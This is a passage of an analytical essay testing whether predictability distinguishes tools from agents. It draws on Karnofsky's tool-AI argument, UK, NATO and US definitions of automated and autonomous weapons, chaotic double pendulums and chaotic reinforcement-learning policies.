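# Is predictability a coherent test for separating tools from agents?

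## The claim, and five things "predictable" can mean

People who write about machines often sort them into tools and agents. A calculator or a route planner is a tool. A human assistant is an agent, and so, on many accounts, is an AI system that plans a trip and then books it. One common test is predictability. On this view, a tool follows rules, so anyone who knows the rules can work out what it will do, whereas an agent may surprise even those who know how it works. UK and NATO military definitions of automated and autonomous systems are close to this. But "predictable" has several meanings, and a machine can be predictable in one sense and unpredictable in another.

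### Google Maps and the coffee machine

The best-known version of the contrast in AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about dangerous AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Karnofsky's example, in a passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can then take, adjust or ignore that route. Karnofsky described the difference as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent executes A.

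This does not depend on prediction. The two programs share their first step, so working out A in advance is equally hard for both, and a planner that displays a surprising route is still a tool. Using predictability to mark the boundary requires a different argument.

The contrast also raised the question of how to state the difference without using the words "tool" and "agent". A programmer chose P in both of Karnofsky's programs, so the difference doesn't seem to be that an agent has its own goals and a tool has goals someone else gave it. It may not be enough to say that an agent acts and a tool only reports, because people act on reports. The writer Gwern makes this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* with Google Maps itself, whose directions change the traffic because so many drivers follow them.

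Karnofsky later put less weight on the distinction. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled once thinking it was a likely reason AI experts seemed unworried, and then dropping that view. A longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that newer methods of training AI seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. That matters for prediction too, because a test that starts from "anyone who knows the rules" assumes that somebody knows them. The terms also remained unclear. When West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked whether Karnofsky's forecast of tool-like AI had held up, one reply called the AI systems of the day "extremely non-agentic". Another disputed this, arguing that the same systems predict humans and humans are agents.

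In a podcast interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari compared a coffee machine that makes coffee in a pre-programmed way with one that studies its owner for weeks and then invents a new drink. Harari argued that only the second is really AI, and that it is "by definition" something whose development we cannot predict. Later in the interview, Harari called AIs agents and "not just tools". Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, called Harari's view erroneous but increasingly dominant, and holds that AI is a tool.

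### The test as two claims

Under the predictability test, a system is a tool if knowing its rules makes its output predictable, and an agent (or "autonomous") if it does not. The test combines two claims, either of which could be false while the other is true.

1. If a system is a tool, knowing its rules makes its output predictable.
2. If knowing a system's rules makes its output predictable, the system is a tool.

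A tool whose output is unpredictable even to someone who knows all its rules would disprove claim 1, and an agent whose output such a person can predict would disprove claim 2. If only claim 1 were true, unpredictable behaviour would still show that a system is not a tool, but predictable behaviour would not show whether it is a tool or an agent. If only claim 2 were true, predictable behaviour would show that a system is not an agent, but unpredictable behaviour would not show which it is.

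Everyone knows how a lottery machine works, but nobody can predict the winning balls, because chance picks them. A defender of the test can exclude this apparent counterexample to claim 1 by restricting the test to systems whose rules leave nothing to chance. That restriction seems fair, so the cases worth examining are mostly ones in which the rules and inputs together determine the outcome.

### A crossing with one button

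As an invented example, a pedestrian crossing has a simple controller that reads a button once a second as either "pressed" or "not pressed". Cars start with green. The controller stores any press it reads while the walkers' light is red. Once the cars have had at least 20 seconds of green and a press is stored, both lights are red for 3 seconds, the walkers get green for 10, both lights are red for another 3, and the cars get green again.

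These rules are a policy, which is a mapping from everything a system has received and done so far to what it does next. An engineer wrote this policy by hand, but a policy can also come from training. This one is also frozen, meaning that it no longer changes while the system is in use. The contents of the controller's memory change every few seconds, but the mapping from histories to lights stays the same.

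The inputs, however, can vary enormously. Sixty readings in a minute, with two possible values each, allow 2^60 different histories, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A computer listing a billion of them every second would need more than 36 years. Over a day or a year, there are far too many to list, and nobody decides beforehand which history will occur. Such inputs are open-ended, meaning that nobody has listed them in advance, because they are unlimited in length or come from a world that reacts to the system.

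People respond to the crossing light by pressing the button when it is red and walking when it is green. The crossing therefore works in a closed loop, meaning its outputs change the world and so change its later inputs. Google Maps is also in a closed loop, through the drivers who use it, even though it never steers a car itself.

### Determinism, and who is predicting

The controller is deterministic because its present state and the next reading fix what it does next. This would be true even if nobody ever tried to predict anything. Predictability, however, is a relation among a system, a predictor, and the predictor's information and available computing power.

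Predictability is distinct from determinism, though the two are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* cites Pierre-Simon Laplace, who described determinism by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore foresee everything. For humans and other finite beings, the entry concludes, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". A deterministic process can be unpredictable to anyone who lacks exact measurements or enough computing power. Now suppose an engineer adds a random delay of up to five seconds before the walkers' green light, with both lights red in the meantime. The controller is no longer deterministic, but anyone can still predict that cars and walkers will not have green together.

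*A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (Abbott, Calude and Svozil, 2015) defines predictability relative to the information the predictor can get. The predictor is a computer program that always finishes and answers 0, 1 or "prediction withheld". It gets its information about each run of the experiment from an "extractor", a device such as a ruler or a clock. An experiment is predictable, relative to a set of extractors, if some program using one of them can reach any number of correct predictions over enough repetitions without ever making a wrong one. In one example, the predictor must say where a cannonball will land, and can find the angle of the barrel only by measuring the muzzle's position to within a centimetre. The best possible forecast therefore depends on the precision of that measurement as well as on the laws of ballistics.

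The computing budget gets the same treatment in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which concerns forecasts of whether an AI system will succeed or behave safely. There the unpredictability Q of a system is the smallest average error that any predictor within a given budget can reach:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], with the minimum taken over all predictors p̂ in the family F_b

The budget b limits resources such as computing time, memory and data. Each p̂ assigns probabilities to the possible results of a run, v is the actual result, and S is a penalty that grows as the prediction diverges from the result. The paper imagines six self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. A formula that uses only how winding the road is can predict the first system's successes quite well. Predicting two other systems requires a formula that uses both winding roads and fog, and even that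 formula seems to fail for the last two. So systems with the same average performance differ in predictability, and their ranking depends on which formulas the predictor may use.

The test therefore has no definite content, even for easy cases, until somebody names the predictor. If the family F_b contains every computable function, Q is zero for every deterministic system, so by claim 2 all of them count as tools, including any that plan, deceive or pursue goals for years. If the predictor is a bright ten-year-old with a pencil, most office software counts as an agent.

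Published definitions limit the predictor in different ways. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting the successes of language models, limits the predictor's computing resources and the information it may use. For example, the predictor may not look at the model's outputs. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) sets much looser limits, allowing the predictor any technology consistent with the laws of physics, provided that the measurements do not destroy the system. Without some limit, every system would count as predictable, because an all-knowing predictor such as God could predict it.

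### Five kinds of prediction

Even after we specify the predictor, we still have to say what it must provide. The crossing is simple enough to show five different answers.

Replay prediction means finding the output by running an exact copy of the system on the exact input. An engineer with yesterday's button log and a second controller can reproduce every change of the lights. This works for any deterministic system that someone can copy, however complicated, so it reveals very little about whether the system is a tool. To predict tomorrow's lights this way, the engineer would need tomorrow's button log, and because of the closed loop, getting it in advance would require copying the whole street.

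Most people probably have advance prediction in mind, which means stating the output before the input is known, or when it is known only approximately. Nobody can say what the lights will show at 14:03 tomorrow, and even rough knowledge of the input may not help. Suppose the cars have had green for a while and exactly one person presses the button shortly before 14:03. If the controller reads the press at 14:02:40, the walkers have had their turn and the cars have green again at 14:03:00. If it reads the press at 14:02:55, the walkers have green at 14:03:00. Someone with good records of the street could still offer odds, say nine to one on the cars. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* would score such a forecast, whereas Abbott and colleagues count only predictions made with certainty.

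Shortcut prediction means finding the output with less work than running the system. Suppose the button jams and reads "pressed" every second. The lights then repeat a cycle of 20 + 3 + 10 + 3 = 36 seconds. We can work out what they show a million seconds after the start of a cycle with one division instead of a million steps. Dividing a million by 36 leaves a remainder of 28, and the walkers have green from second 23 to second 32 of each cycle, so the walkers have green. But *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, according to which nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them.

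Property prediction means showing that every output for a stated set of inputs meets a stated condition, without saying which output occurs. For example, we can prove that cars and walkers never both get green. The controller is always in one of four phases: cars green, both red, walkers green, both red again. It starts in the first, and each phase leads only to the next. In all four, at least one of the two lights is red. The button affects only how long the cars keep their green, so the proof covers all 1.15 × 10^18 histories of a minute, and those of a century, without checking them individually. Someone who cannot say what the lights will show at 14:03 can therefore still rule out the deadly case in which both are green.

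Outcome prediction means forecasting the result a system will bring about without forecasting the actions that lead to it. For example, we can predict that people who press the button tomorrow will get across the road without knowing exactly when the lights will change. This forecast is about the street, so it can fail in ways the controller's rules do not cover, such as a driver ignoring a red light. The gap between predicting results and predicting actions widens with more capable systems. *Unpredictability of AI* uses "unknowability" for our inability to predict an intelligent system's specific actions consistently, even when we know its final goals. Forecasts of results often rest on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals.

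People who use a system often do not want to know its exact output beforehand. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company hopes the wording will be original, perhaps surprising, but it wants to know in advance that the speech will follow the outline, offend nobody and sell the product. Surprising wording is part of what the company asked for, and it hardly makes the language model an agent.

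We can replay the crossing's behavior and prove the property about green lights, and a shortcut exists at least when the button jams. But we can't predict the crossing's behavior in advance unless we can foresee what the pedestrians will do. Hardly anyone would call the crossing an agent, so a defender of claim 1 cannot mean advance prediction with open-ended inputs and has to say which other kind of predictability they mean.

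Every harder case raises the same questions: which of the five kinds of prediction succeed, for which predictor, with what information and how much computing, and whether we would call the system an agent. We must answer the last question without relying on prediction, or the test would be circular. We also have no agreed standard to apply, since *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the term still lacks a standard definition. The paper organises its survey around five dimensions, none of which is unpredictability: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

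## Military definitions of automated and autonomous systems

Armed forces have reason to separate tools from agents because the label can affect which weapons a country may build. They usually call tools "automated" and agents "autonomous". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a guide for commanders and planners who work with drones, gives the plainest official version of the predictability test.

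Under the ministry's definitions, an automated system takes inputs from one or more sensors and logically follows a predefined set of rules to provide an outcome. The ministry wrote that knowing the rules "means that its output is predictable". An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It uses this understanding and its perception of its environment to choose among several courses of action and bring about a desired state, without depending on human oversight. The ministry added that the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft will be predictable, although its individual actions may not be.

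The ministry also said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, a promise that did not cover weapons classed as automated.

### The wording since 2010

Both definitions appear, almost word for word, in an earlier note with the same main title, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010). Companies were calling their aircraft autonomous when the military would not, and the ministry wanted simple definitions to settle the matter. To count as autonomous, a system would in effect have to be self-aware and understand a situation as well as a human does, and no aircraft in service or development came close. The ministry expected people to describe many future systems with very complex control rules as autonomous, but it told readers to call such a system automated if it demonstrably followed pre-written rules and lacked human-level understanding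 of its situation.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) repeated the definitions and this advice, but dropped the word "pre-written" from the advice. A policy that came from training might not have qualified as automated under the 2010 advice, since nobody wrote it beforehand. It could qualify under the 2011 advice, although the definition itself still required "pre-defined" rules.

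The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the 2017 guide. Its web page now directs readers to the ministry's *UK Air Power*, whose 2022 edition uses NATO's definitions of "automated" and "autonomous". The 2017 guide had credited its definition of "automated" to the ministry's own glossary, but the 2023 edition of that glossary, *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm*, has no entry for either word. Under the 2023 edition, staff should look first in the Concise Oxford English Dictionary, then in NATO's terminology database, and only then in the supplement. The ministry's page for the 2025 edition gives the same order.

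NATO defines an automated system as one that responds to inputs by following predetermined rules "to provide a predictable outcome". It defines an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to accomplish desired goals within defined parameters, using acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of the situation, "following an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action".

In its old wording, the UK ministry claimed that predictability follows from knowing the rules, whereas NATO lists it as a further condition alongside the rules. An unpredictable machine that follows rules would therefore refute the UK claim, but under NATO's definition it would simply not count as automated. It might not be autonomous either, since it might have no goals to accomplish.

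### The missing inputs

According to the UK sentence, knowing the rules makes the output predictable, but the output also depends on the inputs. The 2017 guide explains that a drone that loses its radio link might circle or climb to find the signal again, return to base, or fly to a safe area, depending on its procedure. Someone who knows the procedure can say what the aircraft will do if the link fails over a particular hill, but cannot give the flight path in advance because they do not know whether or where the link will fail.

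In the terms used for the pedestrian crossing,

output = policy(history of inputs)

Knowing the rules gives us the policy, but not the history.

*Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014) presents guidance from a multinational, NATO-led study to which the UK contributed. It states that automatic functioning "requires fixed inputs, rules, and defined outputs", whereas autonomous functioning lets a system reach its goals in unpredictable and unstructured environments. It describes automated functions as deterministic and "largely predictable".

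"Fixed inputs", however, could mean that the kinds of input are fixed, as when the crossing's controller can read only "pressed" or "not pressed". The crossing showed that this does not make the output predictable. The phrase could also mean that the actual sequence of inputs is fixed and known. The UK sentence is then true, at least for deterministic systems, because anyone with a copy of the system and enough computing power can run it on the known inputs. But that includes deterministic systems that pursue goals.

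Kuptel and Williams point out that computer algorithms determine how autonomous systems behave. They recommend that armed forces run the same algorithms in simulations to train people and find control flaws before an operation. This is replay prediction, and it works as well for systems they call autonomous as for systems they call automated.

In 2017, the UK Ministry of Defence came close to conceding that predictability depends on a system's inputs as well as its rules. In a passage on legal responsibility, it noted that commanders assume a system will continue to behave predictably after they give their orders, but acknowledged that "predictability is likely to be inversely proportional to mission and environmental complexity". A system's rules can stay the same while its mission gets longer and its surroundings busier. If predictability falls as a result, knowing the rules isn't enough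 to predict what the system will do.

### Output, activity and actions

The definitions apply the word "predictable" to different things, although they appear to contrast predictable systems with unpredictable ones.

| Source | Automated | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2010 to 2017 | Output is predictable to someone who knows the rules | Overall activity is predictable; individual actions may not be |
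| NATO | Outcome is predictable | Course of action is potentially unpredictable |
| Kuptel and Williams | Behaviour is largely predictable, given fixed inputs, rules and outputs | Behaviour may include adapting to unexpected situations |

A single machine can fit both columns of the first two rows. The pedestrian crossing reliably lets walkers across, but nobody can predict when its lights will change tomorrow. The UK text describes an autonomous aircraft in the same way. Predictable results and unpredictable actions normally occur together in any device that holds something steady, because it has to vary its actions to keep the result the same.

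The UK definition says only that individual actions "may not be" predictable, so an aircraft that understood its commander's intent and always did the obvious thing would still be autonomous. Understanding is what separates autonomous systems from automated ones, and unpredictability is a side effect that the ministry expected. The 2017 guide later restates its definition of a fully autonomous weapon and mentions understanding intent and deciding without human oversight, but not predictability.

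The predictability test combines two claims: that knowing a tool's rules makes its output predictable, and that every system with predictable output is a tool. The UK definitions therefore include only the first claim. Under the ministry's advice of 2010 and 2011, a system counted as automated only if it followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

The British government came closer to the full test in a 2016 statement to UN talks on autonomous weapons. It said that the output of a fully autonomous weapon could at times be unpredictable, because "it would not merely follow a pattern of rules within defined parameters". Here "output" applies to the autonomous system, so the contrast is real. But the statement conflicts with NATO's definition, under which an autonomous system does act within defined parameters.

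Whether a system fits the "optimal but potentially unpredictable" part of NATO's definition depends partly on who is observing it. If a system always takes the best course of action and only one course is best, someone with the same goals, limits and information could work out that course, given enough computing power. The course is unpredictable only to people who lack the system's information or cannot do the calculation in time.

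### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a ship's gun that entered service in the 1980s. In its automatic modes, it can detect and fire at incoming missiles by itself. The UK Ministry of Defence listed it among existing automated weapons, along with a later development, Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM). The ministry said the automatic modes serve only to destroy incoming rockets in self-defence, within very limited parameters that a person always sets. These modes exist because a human may not have time to respond to incoming fire.

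Someone who knows those parameters can say what sort of object should make the gun fire, and an engineer with a recording of the sensor data and a copy of the software could reproduce an engagement afterwards. But the crew still cannot predict whether the gun will fire on a given day, when, or in which direction, because that depends on an enemy who is trying to surprise them and may change tactics after seeing how the gun responds. So if "output" means the shots, operators cannot predict the output of the UK's own example of an automated weapon. If "output" means that the gun will attack only certain kinds of object, the output may well be predictable, but then the sentence describes a property of the shots, not which shots occur.

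NATO's definitions do not settle whether Phalanx is automated or autonomous. It follows predetermined rules and has a fairly predictable outcome, which makes it automated. It also acts to accomplish a goal within defined parameters, using a changing picture of its surroundings, which sounds autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, call NATO's definition of "autonomous" too generic because it does not specify whose goals it means, or whether "situational awareness" covers the immediate surroundings or the wider strategic situation.

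Norway excluded such weapons more directly. In 2017 it told the UN talks that some highly automatic weapons already in use are not fully autonomous because they operate within tight limits of space and time. This criterion restricts the situations a weapon can encounter, which the UK sentence needed to do.

The Harpy, an Israeli-made munition, operates within much looser limits. It can hover over an area for up to nine hours looking for radar transmitters and then attack one without human supervision. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* disputes the common description of the Harpy as fully autonomous, on the ground that it cannot learn or change its rules and outputs. Phalanx also follows fixed rules, so a test based on rules puts the two weapons in the same category. But the person who launches a Harpy has far less idea what it will meet over nine hours than a crew that switches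 on Phalanx against an incoming rocket, so a test based on advance prediction could easily separate them.

### Criticism of the UK definition

Most critics of the UK definition have objected to its demand for understanding rather than its claim about predictability. In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence found the UK "out of step" with its partners, whose definitions depend on whether a human intervenes rather than on what the machine understands. Taddeo and Blanchard agree, arguing that AI systems lack the understanding the definition requires and are very unlikely to gain it, so the UK could use increasingly capable weapons while still calling them automated. The campaign group Article 36 similarly complained that the UK's promise not to acquire autonomous weapons could look progressive without constraining anything.

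In 2017 the ministry said that it needed more automation, not more autonomy, and that UK weapons would always remain under human control. The critics' objection still applies, because a promise of human control does not establish which machines are autonomous. A House of Lords committee that reported on AI in weapon systems in 2023 asked witnesses whether the UK should adopt an operative definition of autonomous weapons. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, urged the government to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous and automated functions were already widely used around the world.

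Taddeo and Blanchard compared definitions from twelve states and organisations. Only the UK, NATO and French texts use the words "predictable" or "unpredictable", though China's comes close by describing weapons that learn in ways "exceeding human expectations". In the French text, unpredictability is a consequence of learning, because a weapon that learns could select targets independently of the criteria its programmers had set and would "therefore be unpredictable". Taddeo and Blanchard list autonomy, the capacity to adapt, human control and purpose as the features that recur most often across the definitions, and do not include predictability.

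### The US alternative

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of 2012 defines autonomy without reference to predictability. A weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further human input, even if a human supervises it and can override it. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* calls this the most cited state definition.

Phalanx in automatic mode and the Harpy both appear to meet the directive's definition. The test is whether a human has to do something more before the weapon fires, regardless of whether the weapon understands anything or its shots are predictable. The 2023 version of the directive, which the think tank CNAS (2023) published with annotations, also covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". In that phrase, "automated" describes how targets are chosen and does not mean the opposite of "autonomous".

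The word "select" in the US definition is also unclear. Taddeo and Blanchard report the researcher Heather Roff's criticism that it may or may not include detecting the target. Still, we can settle this kind of question by looking at which steps the machine performs, without first choosing a predictor or a computing budget.

### Predictability as a requirement

In the UN talks, predictability has been both a possible feature of autonomous weapons and something to demand of them. At the 2014 meeting, some delegations called it a key issue. Some experts there wanted to measure autonomy by objective criteria, including the ability to perform pre-programmed tasks without further human action. By that criterion, following rules unaided counts towards autonomy, but under the UK definitions it makes a system automated. In 2019 the negotiators listed predictability among the technology's potential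 characteristics, alongside reliability, explainability and the ability to adapt, but did not make it the dividing line.

For the 2016 meeting, Roff and Richard Moyes wrote a paper on "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real control over attacks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, they listed predictable, reliable and transparent technology among the key elements of such control. Here predictability is a condition a weapon should meet before anyone uses it.

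The legal case for such a condition is strong. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued that this review means foreseeing the weapon's effects, which becomes harder as weapons gain more freedom of action. The UK Ministry of Defence warned in 2010 that autonomous systems might be difficult to clear legally because nobody could reliably predict their actions. In 2017 it addressed this problem for long missions in complex surroundings by calling for some human supervision throughout and a two-way data link to any armed aircraft.

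A rule that autonomous weapons must be predictable does not fit well with the predictability test. If autonomous weapons were unpredictable by definition, the rule would ban all of them, and any weapon that passed would no longer count as autonomous. The rule can separate acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones only if some autonomous weapons are predictable in the way the law requires.

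## A double pendulum and a simulated walker: chaos under known rules

The UK definition of an automated system left out the system's inputs. One way to fix this is to assume that the predictor knows the inputs approximately, as an engineer would after measuring them. For most machines, a small error in the inputs causes a small error in the forecast. In a chaotic machine, the error grows until the forecast is useless, even though the machine's rules may be short and deterministic.

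### Two rods and two weights

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. The University of Sydney's *The Double Pendulum* describes it as two weights on two light rods, free to swing in a single plane. Its state consists of four numbers: the angle and angular velocity of each rod. After release, the pendulum receives no further input, and Newton's laws determine all its later motion.

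*Dynamics of a double pendulum with distributed mass* (2008) describes an experiment with a double pendulum made of square plates. The experimenters released it several times from nearly the same position and filmed each run. The runs matched for a few rotations and then quickly diverged, because nobody can hold a pendulum in exactly the same position twice. This happens only at intermediate energies. When the plates swing gently or spin very fast, their motion is regular.

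The idea comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), he studied three equations for a fluid heated from below and found that imperceptibly different starting states could lead to very different later ones. He wrote that, for the atmosphere, this meant forecasting the distant future "is impossible by any method, unless the present conditions are known exactly". According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, the paper did not use the word "chaos" and attracted little interest at first.

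Lorenz illustrated the growth of errors with a rule simple enough to run by hand. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the number was above a half, subtracts the result from 2. Starting from 0.310, it gives 0.62, 0.76, 0.48, 0.96, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64. Starting from 0.311, it gives 0.622, 0.756, 0.488, 0.976, 0.048, 0.096, 0.192 and 0.384. The gap doubles at every step, from 0.001 to 0.256 after eight steps, and soon afterwards the two sequences no longer resemble each other.

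### The forecast horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical starting states move apart. If the initial gap is δ, then after a time t the gap is roughly

gap(t) ≈ δ · e^(λt)

In Lorenz's doubling rule, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. A negative λ means that nearby states come together, so small errors shrink. A positive λ indicates chaos, provided the system stays within bounds. This condition matters because two different bank balances earning interest at the same rate also move apart exponentially, but they are easy to forecast.

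A forecast stays useful until the gap reaches the largest error the predictor can tolerate, Δ. Setting the gap equal to Δ and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

t ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

The initial error δ appears only inside a logarithm, so better measurement helps very little. Making δ a thousand times smaller adds (ln 1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the prediction time, however small δ was to begin with. Suppose a double pendulum has a λ of 2 per second and the predictor can tolerate an error of 10 degrees.

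| Error in the starting angle | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.01 degrees | 3.5 seconds |
| 0.00001 degrees | 6.9 seconds |
| 0.00000001 degrees | 10.4 seconds |

Forecasting a full minute would require knowing the angle to within about 10^-51 degrees. At the end of a metre-long rod, that is far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives an exponent of 0.906 per unit of model time for Lorenz's equations, so measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by 7.6 units.

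The formula is only approximate, since λ is an average and errors grow faster in some positions than in others. It also assumes perfect knowledge of the rules. *A connection between Lyapunov exponents and sensitive dependence on parameters* (2022) finds that a small error in a double pendulum's masses makes the forecast diverge much as an error in the starting position does. A defender of the predictability test could argue that someone who has the masses slightly wrong doesn't know the rules, but that argument doesn't apply to errors in the starting position, which is not a rule.

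### What we can still say about a pendulum

Of the five kinds of prediction, chaos defeats mainly advance prediction. Replay still works for a simulated pendulum, but not for a real one, since nobody can copy the starting state exactly. (Some programs are hard to predict even when their inputs are known exactly, but that has a different cause.)

Property prediction works too. A pendulum released with too little energy to turn over will never do so, whichever path it takes. Long-run averages can also be predictable. *Flip rate prediction in the double pendulum* (2026) derives a statistical forecast of how often a double pendulum flips, which agrees very well with simulations. Over a long enough period, someone could tell the time by counting flips, and the paper calls the pendulum a "chaotic clock". In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi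 and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) make the general point that single runs of a chaotic system can diverge exponentially while the long-run distribution of its states stays regular.

A double pendulum has no goals and makes no choices, so being unable to predict a system's behavior in advance is not evidence that it is an agent. A pendulum may not count as a tool, but other chaotic systems can, and those would be counterexamples to claim 1, that knowing a tool's rules makes its output predictable. *Restoring Chaos Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vashishtha and Verma, 2019) mentions that chaos helps fluids mix. A paint stirrer with a chaotic paddle would clearly be a tool, even though its owner couldn't predict where the paddle would be in a minute.

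### A walker with a frozen policy

The pendulum's chaos comes from its mechanics, but chaos can also come from a learned policy. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for chaos in policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results.

They used seven simulated tasks. In one, the policy steers a point to a target. In two others, it moves a cart to balance a pole that starts either upright or hanging down. In three, a two-legged figure called the walker has to stand, walk or run, and in the last, a figure called the cheetah has to run. For each task, they trained policies with three methods, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, and repeated each training three times from different random seeds, which produced 63 policies. The policies were frozen during the tests, and both they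 and the simulated physics were deterministic.

To estimate the exponents, Young and Pugeault took 20 starting states for each policy, shifted each state by 10^-4, and followed the differences for 1,000 steps. They rescaled the differences every ten steps to keep them small enough to measure a growth rate. They also ran every task with no controller.

With no controller, the largest exponent was zero in all seven tasks, so small differences neither grew nor shrank exponentially. Under SAC and TD3, the point and cart tasks had negative exponents, so the policy corrected small disturbances. Dreamer V3 produced mild chaos even in those tasks. The walker and cheetah tasks became chaotic under all three methods. In one comparison, changing the angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees made SAC's runs diverge significantly after about 50 steps.

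The horizon formula gives a similar figure. Dreamer V3's walking policies had an average exponent of 0.1614 per step, so an error of 0.0005 degrees would take ln(10,000)/0.1614, or about 57 steps, to grow to 5 degrees. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by 43 steps, in a run that lasts 1,000. A rounding error of one part in 10^16, typical of standard computer arithmetic, would become as large as the quantity itself in roughly 230 steps, so a replay would fail unless the copy rounded every number in the same way.

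Someone who wants to use the walker may not care about the position of each joint as long as it walks. Dreamer V3's walking policies did well on average, scoring 949 out of a possible 1,000. But Young and Pugeault found that the rewards were also chaotic in the walker and cheetah tasks. When they varied the size of a small initial disturbance to a SAC walker, some runs earned far less than others. The average result was therefore predictable, but the result of a particular run could depend on differences too small to measure. Engineers can sometimes prove limits on what a learned controller will do, but a high average score does not establish such limits.

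These results create a problem for the predictability test whichever way we classify the policies. If policies trained with SAC are agents, then the one that steers a point to its target is an agent whose behaviour we can forecast from an approximate starting state, which contradicts claim 2, that every system with predictable output is a tool. If they are tools, then the walker is a tool whose behaviour nobody can forecast for long, which contradicts claim 1. A defender could call the first a tool and the second an agent. But the same method trained both to maximise a reward that a programmer chose. The obvious differences are that the walker has more joints and a harder task, and it would be odd if either made it an agent.

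### Training chaos out, and in

Researchers can change how chaotic a policy is without changing its task. Young and Pugeault did this with Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to simulate possible futures. They had it simulate three futures from the same starting point and penalised the policy when these spread apart. For the standing walker, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065 per step, while the average score barely changed, from 973 to 962. However, most of the tasks remained chaotic, and the exponent for swinging up the pole rose slightly.

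In their follow-up, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) trace the chaos to rewards that leave part of the body unconstrained. For example, the usual reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the policy isn't rewarded for keeping the arms and legs on a consistent path. To fix this, they record 128 runs of a trained policy, pick the one with the highest reward, and train the policy further to stay close to that run in every observed dimension.

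For humanoids that had learned to walk with SAC, this cut the exponent from 0.192 to 0.0034. A thousandfold better measurement now extended the forecast by about 2,000 steps, twice the length of a run, instead of 36. The score rose from 920 to 940. Results were mixed for PPO, another training method. The walker trained to walk became slightly more chaotic, and the humanoids had hardly learned to walk in the first place.

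After this extra training, the SAC humanoid does the same job slightly better, using the same kind of policy. If predictability separated tools from agents, though, the training would have moved it a long way towards being a tool.

A controller can also make a chaotic machine easier to predict. Shah and colleagues rewarded policies for keeping a machine in states where small errors would grow quickly if the controller stopped correcting them. Nobody told the policies to balance anything, but they learned to swing a double pendulum up from its hanging position and hold it almost fully upright, because that is its least stable position. We can forecast this pendulum's position a minute ahead far better than a free pendulum's, even though it has a learned controller pursuing a reward.

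Vashishtha and Verma trained a policy to do the reverse. They set Lorenz's equations so that the motion would normally settle down, and let the policy adjust three constants by up to a tenth. It learned to keep the motion chaotic. They then studied its choices and wrote a one-line rule that lowers one constant by a tenth whenever the third variable is falling. This rule also keeps the motion chaotic, though nobody would call it an agent.

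### A proposed measurement of agency

Chaos and agency can both make behaviour hard to predict, so a measurement that separated them could save part of the test. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) propose one in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*. They record a system's state S, its action A and its next state S′ at every step, and calculate how much these reveal about one another.

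The calculation uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair roll of an eight-sided die has 3. H(A|S) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once we know the state. The mutual information, MI, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Hafez and colleagues' first measure, P, is the share of the total uncertainty that the two ends of a step have in common:

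P = MI(S,A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

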